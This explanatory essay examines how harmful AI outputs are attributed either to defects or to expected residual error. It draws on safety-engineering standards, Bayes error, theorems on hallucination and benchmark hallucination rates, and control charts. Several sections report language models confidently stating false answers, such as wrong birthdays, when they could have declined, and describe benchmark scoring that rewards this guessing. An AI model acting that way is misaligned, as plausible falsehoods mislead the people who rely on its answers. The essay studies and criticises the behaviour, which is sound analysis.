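# Defect or Expected Error: How the Causes of AI Incidents Are Attributed

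## The question and its terms

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a harmful output, somebody usually has to decide what caused it. Attributing the harm means finding that it was due to a given cause, and for AI systems this tends to be a choice between two explanations. The output may result from a defect, a flaw in the product for which people are owed or expect a remedy. Or it may belong to the system's residual error rate, the share of cases it still gets wrong when working as released. Engineers, accident investigators, regulators and courts all have to draw this line, but they draw it in different places, and most of the terms they use predate these systems.

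Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, imagine a computer vision system that detects skin cancer and, according to its developers' tests, will be right 94% of the time. Suppose it classes a patient's malignant mole as harmless, and the patient goes untreated for a year. The maker can reply, perhaps correctly, that the published performance included six wrong results in every hundred and that this was one of them. The patient can reply, perhaps also correctly, that any dermatologist would have caught the tumour, and conclude that a product which misses it is flawed.

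### How a learned system comes to be wrong

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. To build the skin-cancer classifier, developers collect photographs with known diagnoses and choose a type of model, today usually a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. A training procedure then changes the numbers until the outputs match the diagnoses in most of the examples. Cooper and colleagues stress how many human choices go into this: what the system should predict, which data to gather, which of many trained candidates to keep, and what measure to judge them by.

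Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, sets out the same idea mathematically, for use in aviation. A trained model is a function *f* from inputs to outputs. The true function *g*, which is usually unknown, gives the right answer for every input. The model is correct if *f* and *g* agree everywhere. They often differ because the training examples are only a sample and the developers do not know what form *g* takes.

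A model that stops learning once it is on the market is deterministic in Pai's sense, because it gives the same answer, right or wrong, every time the clinic submits the same photograph. Its outputs vary only when its inputs do, as when two photographs show the same mole in different light. Training is another source of variation. Cooper and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers changed only the order of the training examples for a tumour-detection model, and the resulting models differed surprisingly in performance. The released classifier may therefore miss a tumour that a model trained on the same photographs in another order would have caught. Chatbots usually add randomness when generating a response, so the same question can get different answers. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects non-determinism in machine learning with the legal concept of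 arbitrariness, which concerns rules and due process.

What, then, does the 94% tell the patient? Pai defines a model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs:

Pr(failure) = Σₓ w(x) · Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is how often input x turns up in use, and w(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the developers tested 1,000 photographs and the model got 60 wrong, a second run on the same files will produce the same 60 errors. The 6% error rate describes the population of photographs that the patient's came from. It is a fair estimate of the risk before the examination, but it doesn't help identify the cause of a miss, because it includes every wrong answer, whether that came from a mislabelled training set or from a mole that nobody could have judged from a picture.

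The accuracy figure also depends on Pr(x), so a clinic with different patients or a different camera can have a different error rate with the same model. It also combines two kinds of mistake, missed cancers and false alarms. If 50 of the 1,000 test photographs showed cancer, a system that missed all 50 and raised 10 false alarms would score 94%, and so would a system that found all 50 and raised 60 false alarms. If the maker publishes only the overall accuracy, patients can't tell how often the system misses tumours.

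### Who decides, and for what purpose

The company's own engineers want to repair the model. They can act on a suspicion, because a wrong guess wastes only a round of training. If adding photographs of pale melanomas reduces the number of misses, they have little need to know whether the lack of such photographs caused this particular miss.

An accident investigator wants to prevent the next case, and so will look beyond the software, for instance at whether the clinic had anyone check the photographs the system cleared. Investigators often call a factor a root cause if removing it would have prevented the incident and would prevent others like it, so one missed tumour can have several root causes.

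Regulators are responsible for every copy of a product, so a single miss matters to them mainly as a sign that there may be others. According to *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), the European Union's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to monitor a device after sale, report an unexpected rise in the frequency or severity of faults, analyse severe incidents and take corrective action in the field. Whether a rise is unexpected depends on the expected level, so the manufacturer's own estimate of the residual error rate can affect what is reported to the regulator.

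A court must decide whether the patient or the company bears the loss in a particular case. It needs a finding about that case even when the evidence consists of rates across many cases, and the legal tests for a defect differ from the engineering ones. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability, a duty to compensate, from accountability, a duty to step forward and answer for a harm. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if nobody has shown that it behaved badly. Engineers could therefore be right to find nothing worth changing, and the court could still be right to award damages.

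These bodies also differ in whom their findings bind. Cooper and colleagues adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that accountability exists where an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. Courts and regulators are such forums, but a laboratory that studies its own failures is not. If the laboratory concludes that an output was to be expected, nobody outside it has to accept that conclusion.

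### The engineering vocabulary

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that later work on machine learning has built on. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it can lie dormant until something activates it. In the skin-cancer case, the failure is the wrong diagnosis, the error is the misleading numbers inside the network, and the fault is whatever an examiner concludes caused them. Under these definitions, a system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification described the system's function badly. A patient could fairly argue that "94% accurate on our test photographs" is a poor description of finding cancers.

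Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that these terms change meaning between standards. She follows one in which the error can be the human mistake and the fault is the resulting flaw in the software, so the error comes before the fault instead of after it. Statisticians call any wrong output an error, which is the meaning used in "residual error rate".

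The distinction that matters most for attribution is between random and systematic failures. It comes from standards for functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with malfunctions. The general standard is IEC 61508, and ISO 26262 is the version for cars. A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time because hardware has degraded. Engineers can measure how often such parts fail and decide whether the rate is tolerable. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a particular cause, and only a change in the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation will remove it. The mistake behind it is called a systematic fault. The boundary is open to dispute even for hardware. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Morgan (2018) called the definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example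 of stray photons that upset a bit in memory.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that ISO 26262 covers only systematic errors in software. IEC 61508 generally makes the same assumption, because a program does not wear out. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same moment. The crash looks random to the user, but the mistake was in every copy from the first day, and the crash will recur whenever the timing does. Aviation takes this principle furthest. Pai explains that aircraft hardware has to meet numerical limits, such as one failure per thousand flight hours where the effects would be minor, whereas the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They require a stricter development process for software whose failure would have worse consequences.

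Classifying a failure as random or systematic does much to settle arguments like the one between patient and maker. Some number of random failures is acceptable in advance, so the question is whether the rate was too high. A systematic failure comes from a mistake that can be found and corrected, and a low failure rate does not excuse it. Traditional software engineering did not allow for a program that worked properly and was still wrong 6% of the time.

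Carmakers ran into that situation with driver assistance, where a camera system can be free of malfunctions and still fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from such performance limitations, where nothing is broken but the system is not capable enough for the situation. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on driving automation, summarises the standard's account of causes. A component has an insufficiency in its specification or performance, such as too low a detection rate in an obstacle detector. Some combination of circumstances on the road, called a triggering condition, activates the insufficiency, and the component gives a dangerous output. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces the causes one step further back, to limitations in the training data or the model's design.

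The table applies the categories to the missed tumour. The causes in it are invented.

| Category | Possible cause of the miss | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Random failure | A worn memory chip corrupts the photograph before it reaches the model | Replacing the chip |
| Systematic fault | The code that resizes photographs cuts off the edge where the mole lay | Correcting the code in every copy |
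| Performance limitation | The model seldom detects pale melanomas, of which the training set held few | More such photographs, another model, or a restriction on use |

### Where learned systems fit

Only the last row of the table is specific to learned systems, and it could arguably go under any of the headings.

Since a trained model is software, the logic of IEC 61508 would make all its failures systematic. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* draws that inference and treats biased datasets and fragile models as akin to ordinary software bugs, while noting that the standard was not explicit about machine learning. Pai's point about determinism supports this reading, because the classifier will get the same photograph wrong tomorrow as it did today. The difficulty is the requirement that a systematic failure have a particular cause. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*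 (2017) observed that a fault in the training set, the learning algorithm or the layout of the network can only raise the error rate of the finished component. It concluded that little changes, since most failures of ordinary programs are also wrong outputs for given inputs. That seems too quick, because a model without the fault would produce wrong outputs too, so one wrong output cannot reveal a fault that only raises the error rate. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, take nearly the opposite view. They regard the mistakes of learned models, which often arise when the data in use differ from the training data, as a new class of failure, and consider methods that rely on code or design documents ill-suited to it.

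Pai treats misses as random for a practical purpose, setting requirements for a device that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a No Entry sign. The device's learned component may fail to confirm a sign on no more than two flights in 10,000. It looks at twelve successive images and needs to detect the sign in a set number of them. By treating each image as the toss of a weighted coin, Pai calculates that the detector can miss the sign in about one image out of eight and the device will still meet its target. But the results are not independent, since successive video frames resemble each other and the model responds to them deterministically. Pai therefore accepts the coin-toss model for setting the requirement and rules it out for checking whether a finished system meets it. Khlaaf makes the more fundamental objection that measuring software as if it failed at random does nothing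 to uncover the design problems that cause its failures. In the patient's case, the 6% miss rate would be well documented, but nobody would investigate why the misses included pale melanomas.

"Performance limitation" is the best description of the three because it requires neither a worn part nor a wrong line of code, but it doesn't settle the dispute. A detection rate is insufficient only if it falls below a required rate, which someone has to set. If nobody has set one, the maker can attribute a miss to a known limitation, and the patient can argue that the limitation is itself a defect.

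In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brought the categories together in a specification for cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts ISO 26262 for AI components that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 for those that are insufficient, with a model of causes specific to AI. Its scope includes "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", but only in road vehicles, so it would not govern a skin-cancer classifier. It gives no detailed list of requirements that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. ISO considered such a list impossible because of the range of applications and the pace of change. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its system is safe. ISO had marked the specification for revision by February 2026.

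### Calling it a bug

The maker's reply to the patient has a history. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who is also one of Cooper's co-authors, warned that computers were eroding accountability, and one of the barriers that Nissenbaum identified was talk of "bugs". As Cooper and colleagues present it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm when their faulty action caused it. They are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. (The account of blame comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg.)
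2. "Bug" is a name for many different mistakes, among them mistakes in modelling, in design and in coding.
3. Software makers describe bugs as inevitable, a natural hazard of any substantial system.
4. Failing to prevent the inevitable is no fault. Once a mistake goes by the name of a bug, therefore, nobody steps forward, and the public puts up with the harm as the price of "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

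The industry's reasoning in the last two steps is poor. Even if every large program contains some bugs, it does not follow that this one was unavoidable.

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to learned systems, where the excuse is more plausible. These systems have the same kinds of bugs as older software, and they also misclassify. Even the best-trained models make some errors, and developers who see 100% accuracy tend to suspect that the model has fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. Many experts would call these statistical errors a feature of the method. But like bugs, they make it hard to reason conclusively about cause and fault. If makers are allowed to present them as unavoidable, nobody is held responsible for the harm, whether or not the makers are sincere.

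In the skin-cancer example, the developers can say that they expected some misclassifications as long as the system's accuracy stays at 94%. If accuracy drops well below that, they can blame a bug and avoid admitting to negligence or to a model that generalises poorly. Cooper and colleagues describe how a company might alternate between these explanations. When a patient refuses to accept the overall accuracy as an answer, the company says that this particular decision was a bug. If that fails too, it says that the system is performing within its specification.

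They object that a margin of error results from human decisions and is not a fixed property of the system. People chose the photographs and the model, and decided that 94% was good enough to sell. The system performed as promised, but the promise itself may not have been acceptable. Their real-world example is Northpointe, which made a risk-assessment tool for criminal justice. After journalists reported racial bias in the tool, the company blamed the mathematical incompatibility of different fairness measures and pointed to one measure that showed no bias.

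They add that what counts as inevitable changes with technology. Because of new debugging tools and stricter professional norms, some bugs once seen as bad luck now count as sloppy work that programmers must answer for. Machine learning has had the opposite effect by adding kinds of error that people accept as unavoidable. Algorithmic fairness is their example of movement towards accountability. Most researchers traced discriminatory outputs to skewed training data and developed training methods to counteract it, when they could have written the outputs off as bugs or as intrinsic to machine learning. Developers are now expected to do something about the problem. The same could happen with the missed tumour. An error rate of 6% may be the best anyone can achieve one year and careless three years later, so the same miss by an unchanged product may come to look like a defect.

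The argument shows that an error is not excused just because it was expected. It does not show that any particular miss was avoidable, since some melanomas may look so much like harmless moles in a photograph that even the best possible predictor would miss them. It also does not show how often makers use the excuse, because the skin-cancer system is hypothetical and Northpointe is one company. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability for a range of harms, so that the cost of bad luck moves from the victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Under strict liability, a court could award the patient compensation without deciding whether the classifier was defective, but the engineers would still need to know whether there was anything to repair.

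## Error that no model can remove

Even the best possible predictor will miss a melanoma that looks exactly like a harmless mole in the photograph. Statisticians call that predictor's error rate the Bayes error. A maker who says a miss was unavoidable is in effect claiming that the best possible predictor would have missed it too.

In Pai's notation, Pr(x) is how often input x turns up in use. Let Pr(y | x) be the share of cases with that input whose right answer is y. For each input, the best predictor gives whichever answer is most often right, and it is wrong in all the other cases with that input. Summing over the inputs gives the Bayes error:

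R* = Σₓ Pr(x) · [1 − max_y Pr(y | x)]

Pai assumed a true function that gives one right answer for every input. If such a function exists, R* is zero. R* is above zero when identical inputs can have different right answers.

### A floor that depends on the design

In an invented example, a clinic has photographs of 100 lesions that look identical, and 6 of the lesions are malignant. The rule with the fewest errors is to call all of them benign, which is wrong 6 times. Calling 6 at random malignant would lead to about 11 errors on average, because most of those 6 would be harmless and most of the cancers would be among the other 94.

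A further measurement, perhaps of each lesion's thickness, splits the 100 lesions into a group of 6 with 5 malignant and a group of 94 with 1 malignant. The best rule calls the small group malignant and the large group benign. It makes one mistake in each group, so the errors fall from 6 to 2. If the system refers the small group to a doctor, it decides the other 94 cases by itself and gets 1 wrong, or about 1.1%.

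Declining to answer, or handing the case to a person, is called abstention. Here it means that six patients have to wait for an appointment, and the doctor may be wrong too. If the system decided their cases, it would be wrong one time in six, so a referral is worthwhile if it is less than a sixth as bad as an error. If it were less than 1/94 as bad, the clinic should refer everyone and would have no use for the system.

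Like overall accuracy, the formula gives a missed cancer and a false alarm the same weight. Someone who has only the photographs, and considers a missed cancer more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm, would do better to call all 100 malignant and accept 94 false alarms.

The patient can therefore object to the design even if the maker is right that no model could have an error rate below 6% on these photographs. The maker chose to rely on photographs, to have the system answer in every case, and to give both kinds of mistake equal weight.

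### The other parts of the error

Researchers use the term aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice, for the uncertainty that remains once the inputs are given. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could supply. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on which inputs the model has. With photographs alone, the 6% risk is aleatoric, but if thickness is added as an input, a model can learn most of what separates the cancers from the moles.

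Both kinds of uncertainty occur in language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. The question doesn't indicate which type of phone the user meant, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If someone asks for a birthday that the training text never mentions, the uncertainty is epistemic.

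Statisticians split a model's total error further by comparing the model with a series of better ones. The table applies the usual split to a skin-cancer classifier that uses both photographs and thickness and is wrong in 6% of cases. The percentage points are again invented.

| Part of the error | Definition | Points | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | Error of the best possible predictor with these inputs | 2 | Better inputs, or abstention |
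| Limits of the model class | Extra error of the best model of the chosen type | 1 | Another type of model |
| Limits of data | Extra error from fitting that type of model to a finite sample | 2 | More data, or more representative data |
| Failures of training | Extra error because training did not find the best fit to the sample | 1 | A better training procedure |

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the limits of a model class with trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. A trigram model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", because both end in "out of". If the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model must be wrong at least half the time over the two sentences. An engineer who treats the last two words as the whole input would classify this as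 Bayes error, while someone who can read the full sentence would attribute it to a bad choice of model.

In a more recent case, an error looked inherent to language models until a better model avoided it. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 over ten trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

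In practice, nobody can measure the Bayes error directly from the data. Two real photographs are almost never identical, so there is no group of identical cases in which to count the cancers. But any model's error rate on a large, correctly labelled test is an upper limit on the Bayes error. If a rival product errs on 3% of the same photographs, at least half of the first product's 6% was avoidable. The lack of a better rival is much weaker evidence that the errors were unavoidable, since a better one may be possible but not yet built.

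For some tasks, Bayes error is plainly close to zero. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on all four members of a family. Given four attempts, each of the five could solve at least one question in every family. Because people find these questions easy, almost none of the remaining error is Bayes error, even though a failure rate of 2% to 4% might look unavoidable.

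### Facts that appear once

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A birthday has one right answer, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Some theorems nevertheless derive a minimum rate of such errors from how developers train language models.

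Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound for base models. These are models that developers have trained to imitate a large body of text but have not yet adjusted to serve as assistants. For birthdays, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The training text leaves some facts out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out: the share of items that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be a new one. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text appear once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern birthdays that the text had not covered.
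2. A calibrated model gives probabilities that match frequencies, as a good weather forecaster's "30% chance of rain" comes true on about 30% of such days. The model therefore puts about 20% of its probability on birthday statements that are absent from its training text.
3. Most of those statements are false, and the model has no means of picking out the true ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods.

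The theorem assumes that the training statements are independent draws from one distribution, that few of the possible statements are facts, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It gives no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as the results of arithmetic, so a model's maker could not cite it to excuse a wrong sum.

*Innovation* (2026) examines how far the guarantee extends. In one form of the bound, the error term grows with the size of the training text, so the guarantee disappears once the number of training statements exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements divided by a constant that depends on how sparse the facts are. Another version by Kalai and Vempala avoids this but requires an extra assumption about the probabilities of facts. *Innovation* also separates the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from the claim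 about how often it does, and derives new lower bounds on the rate.

### From classifying to generating

Kalai and three colleagues generalised the result in 2025. Kalai and two of the others worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They turn a language model into a classifier to prove that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, of sizes |V| and |E|. Half of the classifier's test cases are valid statements, drawn with the same frequencies as in the training text. The other half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. It can mistakenly accept an error or reject a valid statement, and each kind of mistake implies something about the errors that the language model generates.

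- It may accept errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the language model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time.
- It may reject valid statements. If these make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model puts about a tenth of its own probability on rejected statements. The valid ones can take up only a little of that, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are few of them. The rest goes to errors.

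Adding the two gives the bound:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the language model generates errors, and err_iiv is the classifier's error rate when judging whether a statement is valid. The factor of 2 appears because valid and invalid statements each make up half of the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their actual frequency in the training distribution.

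For example, suppose a birthday is missing from the training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of its cases. With δ at zero, the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model actually names a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

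Combining this with Turing's estimate gives a theorem about "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern. With N training examples, of which a share sr concern a question that the data answer exactly once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. If a fifth of a million birthday examples appear once, the guaranteed minimum for a calibrated model is about 8%. With 100 million examples and the same share it is 18%. The bound is nearly tight, because Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient method of training a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about sr.

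The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has one correct answer in one wording, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the data contain. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors where these conditions do not hold. The theorem also assumes that facts are independent, which is more restrictive. This is true of birthdays, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, but a model can often infer the language of a country's newspapers from other things it has learned about the country.

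### The way out

Calibration is the premise that a developer can most easily give up. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be badly calibrated as an imitation of human text, because people seldom write that they don't know. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because, if δ is above zero, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's score on the pretraining objective, cross-entropy. The later training that turns a base model into an assistant has other objectives. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 showed good calibration before that stage and worse after it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

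"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the hallucinations of finished products largely to the way the field grades them. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model can only gain by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of scoring. The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is then p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should abstain unless it is at least 90% sure.

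A maker cannot use these theorems to calculate how many of a product's falsehoods were unavoidable. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested experimentally how hallucination relates to facts seen once and to miscalibration. They found that the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, and treated the relationship as qualitative. They also note that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which people usually don't know outside the laboratory.

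### Errors on infinitely many questions

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) reaches a broader conclusion with a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. The proof lists all the models in some computable collection as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the right answer to s₀ as something different from h₀'s output, the right answer to s₁ as something different from h₁'s output, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. A second theorem extends this to infinitely many inputs, and a third covers any computable language model. Better training doesn't help, because the list already contains every version of every model.

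The argument needs no assumption about calibration or about facts seen once. Its weakness is that it defines the truth as a function built to contradict the models. The theorem also makes w(x) equal to 1 for infinitely many inputs in Pai's formula for the probability of failure but does not specify Pr(x), so it does not show how often users will ask the questions that a model gets wrong. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, yet users would encounter an error only about once in a million queries.

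*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this reply formally. It proves a stronger version of the impossibility, in which every language model fails on infinitely many inputs for the same fixed set of acceptable answers, and argues that such failures can still have a negligible probability. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because infinitely many inputs may account for almost none of a model's use.

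Abstention is harder to fit into this framework. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) counts a refusal as a failure to complete the task. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces contradicts the request, and silence doesn't fulfil it. Under that definition no system can avoid failure, but a doctor who refers a difficult case to a specialist has also failed. The diagonal theorems are nearly useless for attributing an incident, because they apply equally to a model that is wrong once in a million queries and one that is wrong half the time.

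### How often current models guess

If statistical limits explained most of the false answers that finished products give, leading models would probably give them at similar rates. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes figures that bear on this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a factual test, AA-Omniscience, with 3,000 private questions that models must answer in their own words and without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

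incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

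The table converts four results, which are not shares of all answers, into outcomes per 100 questions. The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and are based on an older set of questions.

| Model and month | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50 | 15% | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 63 | 51% | 19 | 18 |
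| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48 | 4% | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58 | 11% | 5 | 37 |

Every model could have declined every question, so none of the wrong answers was unavoidable in the theorems' sense. The spread from 4% to 59% is good evidence that the rate of guessing depends heavily on how developers build and train their models. A developer who attributes a false answer to the nature of language models has to explain why a competitor's model declines so much more often.

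Whether it is better for a model to guess less depends on the use. Artificial Analysis also calculates a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42, because Astra's extra right answers offset its extra wrong ones. If each wrong answer had deducted nine points, as with a confidence target of 0.9, Argon would have scored about −18 per 100 questions and Astra about −107. With no penalty for wrong answers, Astra would have won easily. The models might have behaved differently if the instructions had stated the penalty.

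A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, either. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In September, Argon's accuracy was five points lower than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, although Argon did far better on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Argon may have withheld some answers that it would have got right, but the published totals can't distinguish those from answers it didn't know. Carbon, its successor, answered more questions correctly and also guessed more often.

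Whether a model guessed is inferred from its results. A lucky guess counts as a right answer and drops out of the calculation, while a falsehood learned from the training text counts as a guess. The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis changed the test, although Google may have altered the model in between. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. Products that can search the web may do better than these figures, but Kalai and colleagues point out that grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

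### Wrong answer keys

For the October version of its test, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised questions that were ambiguous or erroneous. Mistakes of this kind create an error floor that is only apparent, because a perfect model would still lose points wherever the answer key is wrong. If a model's true error rate is e, a share ε of the labels in a yes-or-no test is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, then

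measured error = e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε

If 2% of the skin photographs are mislabelled, a perfect classifier would score 98%, and a classifier with a measured error rate of 6% would have a true error rate of about 4.2%.

Such mistakes persist even in tests that researchers have used for years. *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The answer key was wrong for 63 of 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. These are only about 1% of the questions, but they make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as models improve. If a model appeared to be wrong on 5% of the questions, those 61 could account for more than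 a fifth of its apparent errors. Careful construction reduces such mistakes but does not eliminate them. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) reports an audited error rate of 1.7% for 9,045 questions that people had written and cross-checked, which would mean about 150 faulty questions.

Wrong labels in the training data do more harm, because the model learns them. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of hallucination, as "garbage in, garbage out". If the training data and the test data consistently contain the same mistake, the measured error rate will be too low. Suppose the doctors who labelled the skin photographs judged them by eye and consistently mistook one rare type of melanoma for a harmless mole. The classifier would learn to do the same, and its wrong answers would count as correct on the test. The maker's published error rate of six in every hundred would therefore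 not include missed tumours of that type.

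## Telling a new fault from ordinary variation

A measured error rate can reveal a change even if it is too low, as long as it is too low by the same amount every day. Suppose a system usually gets about 2% of its answers wrong, and today it got 2.6% wrong. Its maker has to decide whether something has broken or the rise is ordinary variation, a question factories faced a century ago.

### Common and special causes

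In the early 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Western Electric, a maker of telephone equipment, proposed that variation in a process has two components. Quality Magazine's *Defining Variability* describes them as chance causes, which are inherent in the process, and assignable causes, which act intermittently. W. Edwards Deming, who worked with Shewhart, later renamed them common and special causes, according to IT Revolution. For a language model, common causes include ambiguous questions and gaps in the training data, while a faulty software update is a special cause.

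Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) describes two mistakes that Deming warned against. One is to blame a special cause for variation that belongs to the process. An engineer who sees 65 errors in a day instead of the usual 50 might rewrite the system's instructions, see 48 errors the next day and wrongly credit the rewrite. Quality engineers call this tampering, and it can increase the variation. If a worker corrects a machine after every item by the full amount of the last deviation, each item's deviation becomes its own random deviation minus the previous item's random deviation, which doubles the variance. The other mistake is to treat a special cause as part of the process, so nobody looks for it.

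Guarding against either mistake makes the other more likely. According to *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shewhart designed the control chart to keep both reasonably rare.

Common causes can be fixed, so a steady error rate is no evidence that a product is free of defects. SPC for Excel's *Dr. W. Edwards Deming and Profound Knowledge* explains that front-line staff can usually find and remove special causes, but only management has the authority to change the process itself. Deming estimated that 94% of problems come from common causes. The shortage of pale melanomas in the skin-cancer classifier's training set is a common cause, because it has affected the error rate since the product's release, but the maker can still correct it.

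### A worked control chart

A control chart plots a measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures how far results typically stray by chance. For an error rate p measured on n outputs a day, the limits are

p ± 3 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a company grades 2,500 outputs a day and 2% are normally wrong, it will average 50 errors a day, with a standard deviation of 7. Limits set three standard deviations from the average are 29 and 71 errors, or about 1.2% and 2.8%. A day with 65 errors is therefore within ordinary variation. The count would fall outside the limits by chance about once a year.

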